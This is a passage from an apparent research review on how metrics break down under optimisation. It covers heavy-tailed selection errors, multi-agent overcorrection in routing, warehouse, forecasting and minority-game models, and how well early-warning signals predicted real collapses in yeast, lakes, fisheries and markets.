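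In one simulated example, a species loses territory to a competitor. Its normal population and the level below which it dies out both shrink in proportion to the territory, while random losses stay the same size. Across 5,000 runs, variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and every population died out within 871 time units. An analyst who tested only for increases in these two measures would have concluded that the population was becoming more stable.

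Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore recommend testing for a change in either direction, unless a model of the system predicts which to expect. Such a two-sided test can raise false alarms, because variance also falls when a system is becoming safer. It can also miss the danger, as Titus and colleagues point out, because a basin may flatten and narrow at once. In their formula, the two changes can leave recovery and small fluctuations exactly the same while the unstable edge moves to an eighth of its original distance and the barrier to escape falls to 1/64 of its height.

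They also suggest that narrowing may be common in systems made of connected parts, such as power grids. Parts that support one another fail less often, but fewer failures are then enough to cause a catastrophe. The observer therefore sees fewer small accidents to learn from.

Even a real fold can occur without the usual signals. In *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) studied a model of young animals, adults and predators. As Boettiger and colleagues summarise it, variance and autocorrelation rose only when random disturbances hit the young animals alone, and then only in the numbers of young. When the same disturbances hit all three groups, no signal appeared. In other models, the populations fluctuate chaotically before they collapse. In one of these, variance falls while autocorrelation rises, and in another, variance does not change.

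The opposite problem is a false alarm, in which the slowing is real but leads to no catastrophe. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model by Kéfi and others in which grazing animals gradually reduce their food supply. The supply declines smoothly, without a threshold, yet variance and autocorrelation both rise to a peak before falling again. The rise can be indistinguishable from the approach to a fold.

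The proxy gap should work best as a warning when the goal declines smoothly. Suppose the goal equals M − M²/40, where M is the metric, so it rises until M reaches 20 and then falls. The gap between the metric and the goal is 0.6 when M is 5, 2.5 when M is 10, and 10 at the peak. A held-out measure would show this gap widening long before further effort became harmful, even if recovery from disturbances did not slow.

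The table summarises these cases. Its last column follows from the structure of the models, not from tests of the proxy gap, and it assumes that a good held-out measure exists.

| Kind of breakdown | Recovery and autocorrelation | Variance | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp threshold, no feedback | No change | No change linked to the threshold | Zero until the break, apart from flickering |
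| Varied thresholds, local failures | No slowing needed | May rise as parts fail | Opens at the first local failure |
| Fold | Recovery slows, autocorrelation rises | Rises | Depends on what the held-out measure tracks |
| Single large shock | No change | No change | Opens after the shock |
| Constant strong noise | No consistent change | No consistent change | Opens after the jump |
| Growing noise | No change | Rises | No steady widening expected |
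| Pressure rising too fast | None, or a late signal | None, or a late signal | Widens if the measure captures the lag |
| Narrowing basin | Recovery speeds up, autocorrelation falls | Falls | No widening expected |
| Smooth decline | No change, or a rise and then a fall | No change, or a rise and then a fall | Widens early |

Someone who has only the record cannot tell several of the rows apart, because an absence of slowing is compatible with complete safety, a sharp threshold, a coming shock or an unlucky run of noise. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers still dispute whether the signals are useful for purely noise-induced tipping. An observer has to know something about how the system works to choose between the rows, and Boerlijst and colleagues warn that people often learn this only after the collapse.

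### When strong selection picks out errors

A metric can also fail without any change in the system, when people simply select the highest scorers from a large pool. The result then depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

They then examine how the goal G changes as people select a smaller and smaller top fraction by the metric M. In most of their cases, the error ξ is independent of the goal. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, although the metric gradually becomes less informative among the top scorers. If the goal has a maximum and the error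 has a somewhat heavier, exponential tail, the goal eventually stops improving but does not fall. If the error follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far from negligible, the goal rises at first and then declines.

For example, suppose candidates' goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5. With a pass mark of 3, the worst candidate needs an error of 3 and the best needs an error of 2, so the best is 2.8 times as likely to pass. With a pass mark of 100, they need errors of 100 and 99, so the best is only 2.5% more likely to pass. Almost everyone who passes does so because of error, and their average goal value falls back towards 0.5, the average of the whole pool.

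Ranking passing candidates by score makes selection worse. With the pass mark at 3, the worst candidates who pass score 5 on average, and the best score about 4.3. Weak candidates need a larger error to pass, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error they need, the more they tend to overshoot the pass mark.

When errors are independent of the goal, the final result is no worse than choosing at random. Harm requires errors that tend to be larger where the goal is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which selection drives the goal down without limit even though the average error is zero at every level of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence and gives an example in which a lighter tail is worse. When the pass mark is ten times the smallest possible error, the goal falls from an average of 1 before selection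 to roughly 0.01 with one heavy tail and to roughly 0.001 with a somewhat lighter one. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing where the large errors occur as well as how heavy the tail is.

This applies to groups because they can select more strongly than any of their members. If ten laboratories each try a hundred methods and the whole field adopts the one with the highest score, the field has selected the best of a thousand, even though each laboratory may have stayed within the range where selection helps.

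Probably no one could estimate the tail in time. The correlation between metric and goal is easy to measure in ordinary data, but it is a poor guide. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, selecting at least the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9 and at least the top 14% when it is 0.99. In another of their cases, however, the same kind of calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 256, while the decline starts only at about 1 in 4 million.

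Estimating the tail directly requires examples of extreme errors, which are rare in ordinary samples. If someone checks 1,000 randomly chosen cases against a held-out measure, there is a 90% chance that none has an error among the largest 1 in 10,000. Checking the highest scorers first would help, but it can't show what errors will look like under stronger selection than has already occurred. A heavy tail in the sample is therefore a useful warning, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the tail is light.

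A heavy tail may also not exist until people start to use the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the system shows. The metric underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the metric scored 986 on the goal, when the best available score was 56,539. This is only one deliberately simple simulation, but it shows how a test on fixed data could miss errors that the system itself causes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls for studies of how common heavy tails are in real metrics.

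### Is extremal breakdown usually without warning?

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that extremal Goodhart involves sharp changes in behaviour, "often with little or no warning". They argue that weak optimisation stays within the range where the metric works, so experience in that range gives no evidence of what happens outside it, and anyone predicting the effects of strong optimisation has to extrapolate.

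Demski and Garrabrant have the same worry about quantilisation, a remedy in which an agent picks at random from its better options. If the average error across all options is c, choosing at random from the top fraction f overestimates the result by at most c/f on average. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% makes this bound ten times larger. Someone could keep lowering f, see better results each time, and then meet what Demski and Garrabrant call a "possibly sudden" failure.

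The argument is sound for a sharp threshold that is the same everywhere, as in Manheim's models. It is much weaker for model insufficiency, the other form of extremal Goodhart, where the curve was bending all along and a held-out measure could reveal the bend. It also does not hold where pressure weakens the system's recovery, or where some parts fail well before the rest. Demski and Garrabrant argue informally and mainly about single agents, and nobody seems to have counted how many real metrics belong to each kind, so "often" is a judgement.

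Manheim's own examples suggest that real cases could give more warning than his models do. The equations give no warning because they leave out time and reduce everything to a single threshold. Fish stocks take time to recover, so their recovery can slow before they collapse. Academic fields differ in how much bad statistical practice they can absorb, so the weakest might fail visibly while others still hold. Someone could detect these warnings only by measuring the fish stock itself, or repeating the weakest field's experiments, before the general failure.

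## How do the signals change when many agents adapt to one another?

In the fishery, each agent took a fixed catch and never reacted to the others. Many real agents react to conditions that others helped create, as when drivers switch roads after a traffic jam or traders buy when a price looks low. If enough agents correct the same error at once, together they overshoot. A group close to instability for this reason produces a different statistical pattern from a system close to a fold, and the usual test for rising autocorrelation can miss it.

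### Twenty agents and one warehouse

Suppose N software agents manage the stock of one warehouse. Every evening, each of them sees how far the stock is from its target and orders or sells enough to correct 10% of the error. None of them allows for what the others will do. If x is the error, then

x(t+1) = (1 − 0.1N) x(t) + noise

The noise is the day's unpredictable sales, with a variance of 1. A single agent removes 10% of the error overnight, and ten together remove all of it. Fifteen agents order one and a half times what the warehouse needs, so a shortage of 10 becomes a surplus of 5, then a shortage of 2.5. With 20 agents, a shortage of 10 becomes a surplus of 10, and the swings never die out. With 21, each swing is 10% larger than the one before.

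In this model, the lag-1 autocorrelation equals the multiplier 1 − 0.1N, and the variance equals 1 / (1 − autocorrelation²). The last column of the table gives the variance that someone recording only two-day averages would measure.

| Agents | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Variance of two-day averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
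| 15 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 5.26 | 0.26 |

Autocorrelation falls with every agent that arrives. An observer who expects it to rise towards 1 as danger approaches would conclude that the warehouse is becoming more stable, which is true only up to the tenth agent. Variance falls until the tenth agent and then rises, but most of the rise comes late, and with 19 agents the variance is only back to its level with one agent. If the agents arrive one at a time, Kendall's tau over the whole period is −1 for autocorrelation and 0 for variance, so neither signal would raise an alarm.

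Recovery slows as the number of agents nears the limit. A disturbance takes one day to halve with 15 agents and almost a week with 19. But the remaining error changes sign every day, so the slowing appears as an autocorrelation close to −1. A monitor can catch this by treating values near −1 as dangerous, as well as values near +1. A negative value is fairly easy to detect, since 50 daily measurements with 15 agents would give −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.12.

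The autocorrelation can also be used to estimate how far away the limit is. It falls linearly as agents are added, so someone who measures 0.5 with five agents and 0.2 with eight can extend the line to −1 and predict that the limit is at 20 agents. Like Wissel's method for the fishery, this requires knowing the pressure (here, the number of agents) at each measurement, and it assumes that new agents behave like the old ones.

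Averaging can hide the warning. Surpluses and shortages on alternate days cancel out, so the variance of two-day averages keeps falling until the system fails. Removing trends carelessly can create a false warning, since subtracting a three-point moving average from pure noise produces an autocorrelation of −0.67.

The instability comes from agents acting at the same time on the same information. If 20 agents took turns, each seeing the error the previous one left, they would reduce the error each evening to 12% of its size at the start of that evening and never overshoot. The software that staggered car charging in Alberta worked on a similar principle.

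### Drivers who switch roads

The warehouse model is linear, but mathematicians have proved similar results for more realistic learners. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a population of drivers who choose between two roads every day. Each road's travel time rises in proportion to its traffic. Drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard method in which each driver multiplies the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's travel time yesterday, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. A larger step size ε makes drivers react more strongly.

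The calculation is a mean-field theory, meaning that each driver responds to the average behaviour of all the others. If x is the share of drivers on the first road, tomorrow's share is

x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)))

Here b is the share at which the two roads take equally long to drive, and a is the total traffic N multiplied by ln(1/(1 − ε)). The split b is also the best one for the drivers as a whole, so below the breakdown point their learning benefits them as a group.

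Close to b, each day multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). The split is therefore stable only while

a < 2 / (b(1 − b))

For two identical roads, b is 0.5 and the limit is 8. Drivers reach the limit at about 76 units of traffic with a step size of 0.1, and at about 796 units with a step size of 0.01. With a smaller step size, it takes more traffic to cause the problem, but enough traffic will cause it at any fixed step size.

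Past the limit, drivers on identical roads settle into a two-day cycle, a change mathematicians call a period-doubling bifurcation. When a is 10, the first road carries about 14% of drivers one day and 86% the next, and the average cost is about 50% above the minimum. As traffic grows, the average cost approaches twice the minimum, because almost everyone takes the same road one day and the other road the next. If the roads differ, further growth in traffic eventually leads to chaos. Some sequences of daily traffic that start almost the same then repeatedly separate and come back together, so small errors in measuring today's traffic ruin long-range forecasts.

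The average split remains exactly b throughout, even in chaos. A traffic authority that used the average share on each road as its metric would see a perfect result while journeys became much slower. The cost depends on the variance:

average cost / lowest possible cost = 1 + variance / (b(1 − b))

The proxy gap between balanced average traffic and actual journey times is zero up to the limit and opens only beyond it. The theorem has no noise, so variance gives no earlier warning there. In real traffic, small random disturbances would give daily traffic a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 1 − ab(1 − b), as in the warehouse, which is −0.9 at 95% of the limit. The authority could detect the approaching limit in daily counts, but probably not in monthly averages.

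### How general is the result?

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, extended the theorem to a much wider class of learning rules. In these, drivers choose the mix of roads that would have been cheapest so far, subject to a penalty that discourages extreme choices. The split is stable while

a < −2Ψ′(b)

where a is now simply traffic times step size, and −Ψ′(b) measures how sharply the penalty curves at the equilibrium. For identical roads, multiplicative weights again gives a limit of 8, while another common penalty, the log-barrier, gives 16. The choice of learning rule can therefore double the traffic that a system can take. Under every rule in the class, the multiplier falls in a straight line from 1 to −1 as a rises, so an observer could extrapolate to the limit without knowing the rule.

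A system can recover well from small disturbances and still be unsafe. With an unusual penalty and b = 0.61, the equilibrium is stable up to a = 3.28, yet Bielawski and colleagues proved that chaotic paths already exist at a = 3.25. At that value, small disturbances die out, but a large one can leave traffic swinging indefinitely. A test that uses only small disturbances could miss this. In this example it would probably still raise an alarm, since the multiplier is already about −0.98, but the theorem does not guarantee a warning in other cases. For the most common penalties, including the two above, a stable equilibrium attracts every starting split that uses both roads.

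Chotibut and colleagues show that even if agents steadily shrink their step sizes as they learn, this does not prevent chaos when the population grows fast enough to compensate. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of rules that adjust the rate in response to events. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments in which people used much larger steps than the standard guarantees allow, so people may not be cautious learners.

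*Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) notes that few researchers have directly studied how rare, high-impact events affect populations of agents that adapt to one another.

### Forecasters who change what they forecast

The same equation appears in performative prediction, a setting closer to machine learning, where predictions alter the outcome being predicted, as when a fund forecasts a price and then trades on the forecast. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) considers several agents who all try to predict the same outcome. Each agent i has an influence λᵢ on the outcome, which for a fund could be its capital, and the total L = Σλᵢ is the collective influence.

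Each agent repeatedly adjusts its model to reduce its own prediction error. Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, sufficiently small learning rates bring all the models to a point that is both stable and optimal, even if the agents learn at somewhat different rates. They also proved a converse for models with two features and a shared, fixed learning rate. However small that rate is, the predictions become chaotic once the agents' collective influence exceeds a threshold, which Piliouras and Yu call the carrying capacity.

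In their worked example, the learning rate is 0.05 and the stable point is 0.7. If every agent has an influence of 1 and all start from the same model, the routing-game formula gives a multiplier of

1 − 0.21(1 + L)

This value is 0.58 with one agent, close to zero with four and −0.89 with eight. With nine, it falls to −1.1 and the predictions no longer settle. Halving the learning rate raises the largest number of agents for which the predictions settle from 8 to 18. In the simulations, the predictions and their errors were chaotic at L = 14, even when the agents had only noisy estimates of how to improve.

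As in Manheim's Model 1.2, the danger depends on a sum that no agent can see. Unlike that model, this system shows a warning sign. As it nears the limit, successive forecasts increasingly alternate above and below their average.

In all these models, the autocorrelation is 1 − P, where P is the fraction of a small shared error that the group corrects in one step. Correction is fastest at P = 1, and stability ends at P = 2.

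| Model | Combined correction P | Limit in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.1N | 20 agents |
| Two roads, multiplicative weights | ab(1 − b) | a = 8 for identical roads |
| Two roads, wider class of rules | a / −Ψ′(b) | a = 16 for the log-barrier and identical roads |
| Performative prediction | 0.21(1 + L) | L of about 8.5 |

A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when autocorrelation falls well below zero, because the group is then already overcorrecting. This gives a margin of up to half the eventual limit, but only if the monitor measures at least as often as the agents adjust. Measuring every second step would turn an autocorrelation of −0.9 into +0.81, which looks like the approach to a fold, and measuring every tenth step would give about 0.35.

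### Competing to be in the minority

Overshooting is easiest to predict when agents respond alike. In *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population*, Lamper, Howison and Johnson (2001) studied agents with different decision rules and looked for a warning sign in how closely those rules agreed.

The agents play a version of the minority game. In each round, an agent chooses 0 or 1, and those on the less popular side win, much as a driver benefits from picking the emptier road. In the main version there are 101 agents, and everyone sees which side won each of the last three rounds. That gives eight possible histories. A strategy specifies a choice for each history, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies.

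Each agent starts with two randomly assigned strategies. It tracks how often each would have won over the last 100 rounds and plays the better one if that strategy would have won at least 53% of the time. Otherwise the agent sits out the round. Coin tosses break ties. The excess demand is the number of agents choosing 0 minus the number choosing 1. Its running total looks much like a market price, with mostly random movement and an occasional long run in one direction.

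A strategy's recent score is a proxy for its chance of winning the next round. The score is useful while few agents act on it. When most high-scoring strategies recommend the same side, that side becomes crowded and those strategies lose. Agents who each sensibly follow the best score can therefore make the score misleading for everyone.

The forecasting method begins with nothing but the record of the game. The researchers ran this record through many trial games with different settings, such as the length of memory, to find a "third-party" copy whose behaviour matched the original. At each step, they counted the active strategies in the copy, meaning those with scores high enough to play. If S₀ of them recommend 0 and S₁ recommend 1, the forecast for excess demand is a normal distribution with

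mean = b(S₀ − S₁) and variance = c(S₀ + S₁)

where b and c are constants fitted to the record. With ten active strategies for 0 and two for 1, the mean is 8b and the variance is 12c. With six on each side, the variance is the same but the mean is zero, so the direction is a coin toss. The best-fitting copy turned out to have the same settings as the original game. The researchers did not need to know which agent held which strategy, as long as the agents' strategies covered the available range reasonably well.

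To look several rounds ahead, they followed every possible sequence of winners through the copy and weighted each sequence by its probability. This gives a mixture of normal distributions for the total price change. When the forecast's mean is large compared with its standard deviation, the price is likely to move a long way within a narrow band, so they called such periods "predictable corridors".

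The researchers first checked the method on 1,000 new one-step forecasts, and the outcomes matched the predicted distributions. The squared errors were about 40% of those from forecasting no change. They then took a run of 5,000 steps, fitted the copy to the first 3,000 and examined the 20 largest changes in the remainder. About half of these fell within tight corridors, so their size and direction were predictable. For the rest, the corridor was wide, and the method usually predicted the direction but not the size.

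This signal differs from rising variance because the system becomes more predictable before a large change. As more active strategies agree, the range of likely futures narrows relative to the expected movement. A rolling window of past prices might not show this, since the agreement is in how agents would respond to the current history.

The test starts from known large changes, so it shows how many of them had a tight corridor, but not how many tight corridors were followed by little change. The checks on the forecast distributions make frequent false alarms less likely, because a tight corridor with a large mean is itself a forecast of a large change, but they do not provide an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate.

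### Small crashes to prevent large ones

In *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective*, Lamper, Jefferies and colleagues (2002) identified how agreement builds up and proposed a simpler quantity to watch, the weight of each history. An observer calculates a history's weight by counting how often one side won immediately after it, within the agents' memory, and subtracting how often the other side won.

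Suppose that after three wins in a row for side 0, side 1 won the next round 12 more times than side 0 did. Strategies that recommend 1 in this situation have gained a net 12 points, and those that recommend 0 have lost 12. The next time side 0 wins three in a row, most active strategies will recommend 1. Side 1 becomes crowded, side 0 wins again and the history stays the same, so the agents repeat their mistake. The popular strategies lose a point each time. In the simplest case, their agreement disappears and the run ends after at most about as many rounds as the weight, here 12.

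An observer can calculate these weights from the public record of winners. Lamper and colleagues suggest estimating the weights, watching for a large build-up, and, if one appears, keeping the system away from that history until the weight has fallen. They also looked for individual coin tosses that set off large changes and found none. The changes came from agreement that had built up across the whole population.

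In *An Investigation of Crash Avoidance in a Complex System*, Hart, Lamper and Johnson (2002) started a game of 101 agents from fixed conditions and traced all 949 paths it could take over 56 steps, depending on the coin tosses. On most paths, the price fell sharply between about steps 33 and 50. Price changes on different paths became very similar as the crash began and diverged widely when it ended. The crash was therefore highly likely, but not certain, 33 steps before it began.

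The paths that ended better than average had generally fallen more before the crash. On those paths, three downward moves in a row were just over twice as likely to lead to a fourth. Small early falls had reduced the build-up of scores that would otherwise drive the large one. Hart and colleagues therefore propose "immunisation", in which a manager provokes small drops to avert a bigger one. At some moments, changing a single agent's choice would be enough.

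They inferred this by comparing possible paths, not by running a manager through many games. The comparison is better than one using historical data because the paths had the same starting conditions and differed only through coin tosses. But it covers only one crash, which they describe as typical, and they don't estimate how often immunisation would fail or cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened.

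A real observer also sees only one path, and Hart and colleagues acknowledge that this observer could say little about the crash until it was obvious. A fitted copy can generate the other paths, but only if it is the right kind of model. The original test fitted minority games to data from a minority game, so the candidates always included a correct model. The method also relies on all agents seeing the same information. If some agents saw ten past rounds, others saw none and a third group read the news, no single record would determine which strategies were active.

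### Tests on real prices

Johnson, Lamper and colleagues (2001), in *Application of multi-agent games to the prediction of financial time-series*, tried the approach on hourly dollar-yen exchange rates from 1990 to 1999. The game predicted the direction of the next move correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% on an artificial random series. They demonstrated the corridors only on simulated prices.

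Andersen and Sornette (2004), in *A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems*, pointed out that some strategies recommend the same choice two rounds from now whatever happens in the next round. If more than half of all agents are using such strategies and making the same choice, the outcome two rounds ahead is practically certain. Such a majority would almost never form among 101 agents choosing strategies at random. In their simulated minority game, it formed in 17.5% of rounds because adaptation had aligned the agents' strategies.

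Andersen and Sornette fitted ten games to 61 days of the Nasdaq Composite share index and tested them on the next 62. The games predicted the market's direction correctly on 53% of all 62 days, 67% of the 39 days with stronger predicted agreement and 82% of the 17 days with even stronger agreement. The probability of getting 14 of 17 right by luck is below 1%. However, they reported results for ten levels of agreement, and at the next level up the success rate fell to 70%, based on only 10 days. The pattern is encouraging, but two months of one index is very little evidence. The games' forecasts of the price over the whole period were poor.

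Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2013), in *Grand canonical minority game as a sign predictor*, called the dollar-yen result unreproducible because the paper reporting it did not give the game's main settings. In their own tests, the best predictor was a "game" with a single agent that held every strategy, since additional agents with worse strategies only added noise. On futures for an index of Warsaw shares, it correctly predicted the direction of about 70% of moves, compared with 68% for a simple linear filter. Most of the success came from one rule, expecting each move to reverse.

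That finding weakens the case that predicting prices this way reveals anything about a crowd. It does not directly contradict the 2001 simulations, because Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki scored ordinary moves rather than rare large ones. But none of the three studies tested whether large changes in real prices come after tight corridors, and none tried immunisation on a real system. The result that half of large changes are predictable still applies only to simulated agents whose type of decision rule the observer already knew.

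## How well have the signals predicted real collapses in fisheries, lakes and markets?

Slower recovery and rising variance have predicted collapses well in laboratories and experimental lakes, where researchers controlled the pressure on the system, but poorly in long records from the wild. All of this evidence applies to group overoptimisation only by analogy. Fisheries are the closest match, because many crews each try to raise their own catch from one stock.

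### Yeast with a known limit

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew yeast in sucrose, a sugar that the cells break down outside themselves. Each cell feeds partly on what its neighbours have digested, so a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day they moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sucrose and discarded the rest, which acts like a death rate. At a dilution factor of 750, one cell in 750 survives the day's transfer.

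The researchers first looked for the dilution factor above which no yeast culture could survive, by starting cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors. At factors from 500 to 1,600, dense cultures settled at a steady level and sparse ones died out. As the factor rose, the steady level fell and the density needed for survival increased, until the two met at the limit, a fold bifurcation. A later yeast experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, estimated the limit at about 1,505.

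Dai and colleagues then followed at least 46 identical cultures at each dilution factor for five days. The standard deviation of the density began to rise at a factor of about 1,000, roughly two-thirds of the way to the limit. It eventually more than doubled, and grew more than fourfold relative to the average density. Slowing appeared later, beyond a factor of about 1,200, where the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. This implies that the lag-1 autocorrelation of daily measurements rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, showed no consistent change, although some theorists had proposed it as a warning.

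The signals also matched a real loss of resilience. When the researchers added salt for one day, cultures at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones died out.

Forecasting a real collapse is harder than detecting warning signals in laboratory cultures. With 46 copies of a culture held at the same pressure, five days are enough to estimate the variance, but a fishery manager has one stock under pressure that keeps changing. Dai and colleagues also compared settled cultures at different dilution factors, so they did not test whether a warning would come in time. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reproduced their trends, but it used the same data and so is not independent confirmation.

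### Lakes where an alarm stopped the pollution

Ecologists have also tested the signals in whole lakes. Carpenter (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to one lake and left another unchanged for comparison. The bass gradually reorganised the food web, and Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that variance and autocorrelation rose as the change approached.

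Michael Pace and colleagues acted on early-warning signals in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017). They gradually added nutrients to a lake to provoke a bloom of cyanobacteria, the microbes that turn polluted lakes green. A second lake received no nutrients and a third received them continuously. The team decided beforehand how far variance and autocorrelation could rise before they would stop adding nutrients. When the signals reached that point, they stopped, and the levels of algal pigment and oxygen soon fell back to those of the untouched lake. The third lake had a large bloom. Pace puts the warning time at more than two weeks in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (Samarrai, 2017).

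This is probably the best evidence that people can use the signals to prevent a collapse, since the team fixed the rule in advance and followed it. But it comes from one alarm in one lake, and nobody can know how large the bloom would have grown otherwise. The researchers also controlled the whole nutrient supply and could shut it off at once. Around most lakes the nutrients come from many farms and towns, and persuading them all to stop could easily take longer than two weeks. Pace said it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

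*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* covers six seasons of added nutrients, five of which produced a bloom. At least one signal preceded each bloom's peak, but the lead time ranged from 1 to 57 days, and one day is too short to do much. Counting a warning from any one of several signals as a success also makes success easier. If an analyst watches six independent signals, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a season, there is a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. With only one bloom-free season, the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms. In a later experiment, *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compared standard deviation and autocorrelation, both over time and across the lake's surface. Of the two signals measured over time, it reports advance warning from standard deviation.

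All these experiments compared the altered lake with an untouched one nearby. A hot summer makes both lakes fluctuate more, so the difference between them is a better sign of an approaching collapse than a rise in either. Most historical records have no such comparison.

### Whales, cod and salmon

Fishing crews tend to overfish as a group even when each one calculates correctly. The standard fishery model that Li and colleagues set out implies that ten identical fleets, each maximising its own profit, fish about 1.8 times as hard as would be best for all ten together. Dai and colleagues name the sardine stocks off California and Japan in the 1940s and Canadian cod in the 1990s as likely examples of collapse through a fold bifurcation. Missing a warning can have lasting consequences. According to *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, the fishing ban that followed the cod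 collapse has lasted 30 years, with few signs of recovery.

The most encouraging historical result comes from industrial whaling. *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse of whale stocks* (Clements and colleagues, 2017) used records of whales caught in the twentieth century. The whales' average length fell by up to 4 metres over 70 years, and warning signals were detectable up to 40 years before the global collapse. Combining length with abundance gave fewer false alarms than abundance alone and needed a shorter record.

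Much of that success came from measuring the whales' average length, which is a different kind of evidence from slow recovery. A falling average suggests directly that hunters have removed the big, old animals, and length is easier to measure than the number of whales in an ocean. It therefore added information that the usual statistics on abundance could not supply. However, the study began with stocks already known to have collapsed, and a warning 40 years ahead gives little idea of when to act.

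In *On signals of phase transitions in salmon population dynamics* (2014), Krkošek and Drake compared 120 stocks of Pacific salmon, including healthy ones, instead of starting from collapses. They asked whether stocks with growth rates close to zero fluctuated more and recovered more slowly. This was true of pink salmon, while sockeye showed no clear pattern and chum fell in between.

The likely reason is the age at which the fish breed. Pink salmon all breed at two years old, so a bad year hits a whole generation at once. Sockeye from one generation breed at several ages, which spreads the damage over several years and smooths the record. A similar problem could arise wherever a total combines groups that respond at different speeds. The comparison shows only that weak stocks of one species look different from strong ones, and does not test whether anyone watching a single stock could have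 raised the alarm in time.

### Long records from lakes and seas

Broader tests, which include many populations that never collapsed, give worse results. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) analysed 126 records of organisms from algae to seabirds in British lakes and the North Sea, with an average length of 39 years. They defined a turning point as any significant change between rising, falling and level numbers, and counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

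For variance, there were 170 cases of a warning, a turning point or both. Only 9% were correct warnings, while 53% were false alarms and 38% were turning points without a warning. So about 15% of the warnings were correct, and about 20% of the turning points had a warning. Autocorrelation did slightly better, at about 21% and 24%.

Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were linked in time more closely than chance would explain. Two of the 35 records with turning points showed such a link (an alga and the pike in the southern half of Windermere). Chance alone would produce about two at the conventional 5% significance level.

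Burthe and colleagues defined turning points broadly, including recoveries and gentle changes of direction as well as collapses. The signals might perform better before real fold bifurcations. The team accepts that this could explain some of the failures, but points out that in theory the same signals should also appear before some smoother changes.

Gsell (2016) tested four common signals on five freshwater systems, looking only at sudden, lasting changes that ecologists understood well. Resource (2017), the magazine of Wageningen University, reported that some of the cases showed signals in advance, but that these were ambiguous. Gsell thought that better data might help, since the samples came only once every week or two. Marten Scheffer, whose review had made the signals famous, told the magazine that nobody can ever predict a shift, because chance always plays a part. His group now called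 the signals indicators of resilience instead of early-warning signals. The salted yeast supports this more modest claim, that the signals may show that a disturbance could more easily make a system collapse, but not that a collapse is about to happen.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) first checked which changes looked like folds. It treated the algae and the tiny animals in each of nine lakes as separate groups, 18 in all. To qualify, a group had to jump suddenly in time, jump when plotted against temperature and nutrients, spend its time around two distinct levels, and show some hysteresis. Only four groups qualified, each in a different lake. Several other lakes had changed abruptly without meeting the tests, so a sudden change in a lake is often not the kind that the theory describes.

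They then tested the signals on 44 records from groups that had gone through such a transition and 242 from groups that had not. To favour the signals, they prepared the data in whichever way worked best on the transitions. Even so, the classic method, a rolling window on one species group at a time, had only a 29% chance of classifying a yearly record correctly. The best method combined several records and added new data to a growing window. Its chance was 59% on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, but the uncertainty was so large that neither result was clearly better than a coin toss.

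One weakness of this test is that O'Brien and colleagues expected each type of plankton to reflect what happened to its whole group. Some types respond much more strongly than others, and picking the right ones requires a model of the lake, which most people who want a warning don't have.

### Stock markets

Guttal and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, studied major stock market crashes over the past century in three American share indices, the German DAX and the British FTSE. In all five markets, variance rose strongly before crashes, but recovery did not slow. They concluded that the crashes probably came from growing random disturbances in a market that was nowhere near a fold. They also warned that rising variance can give false alarms.

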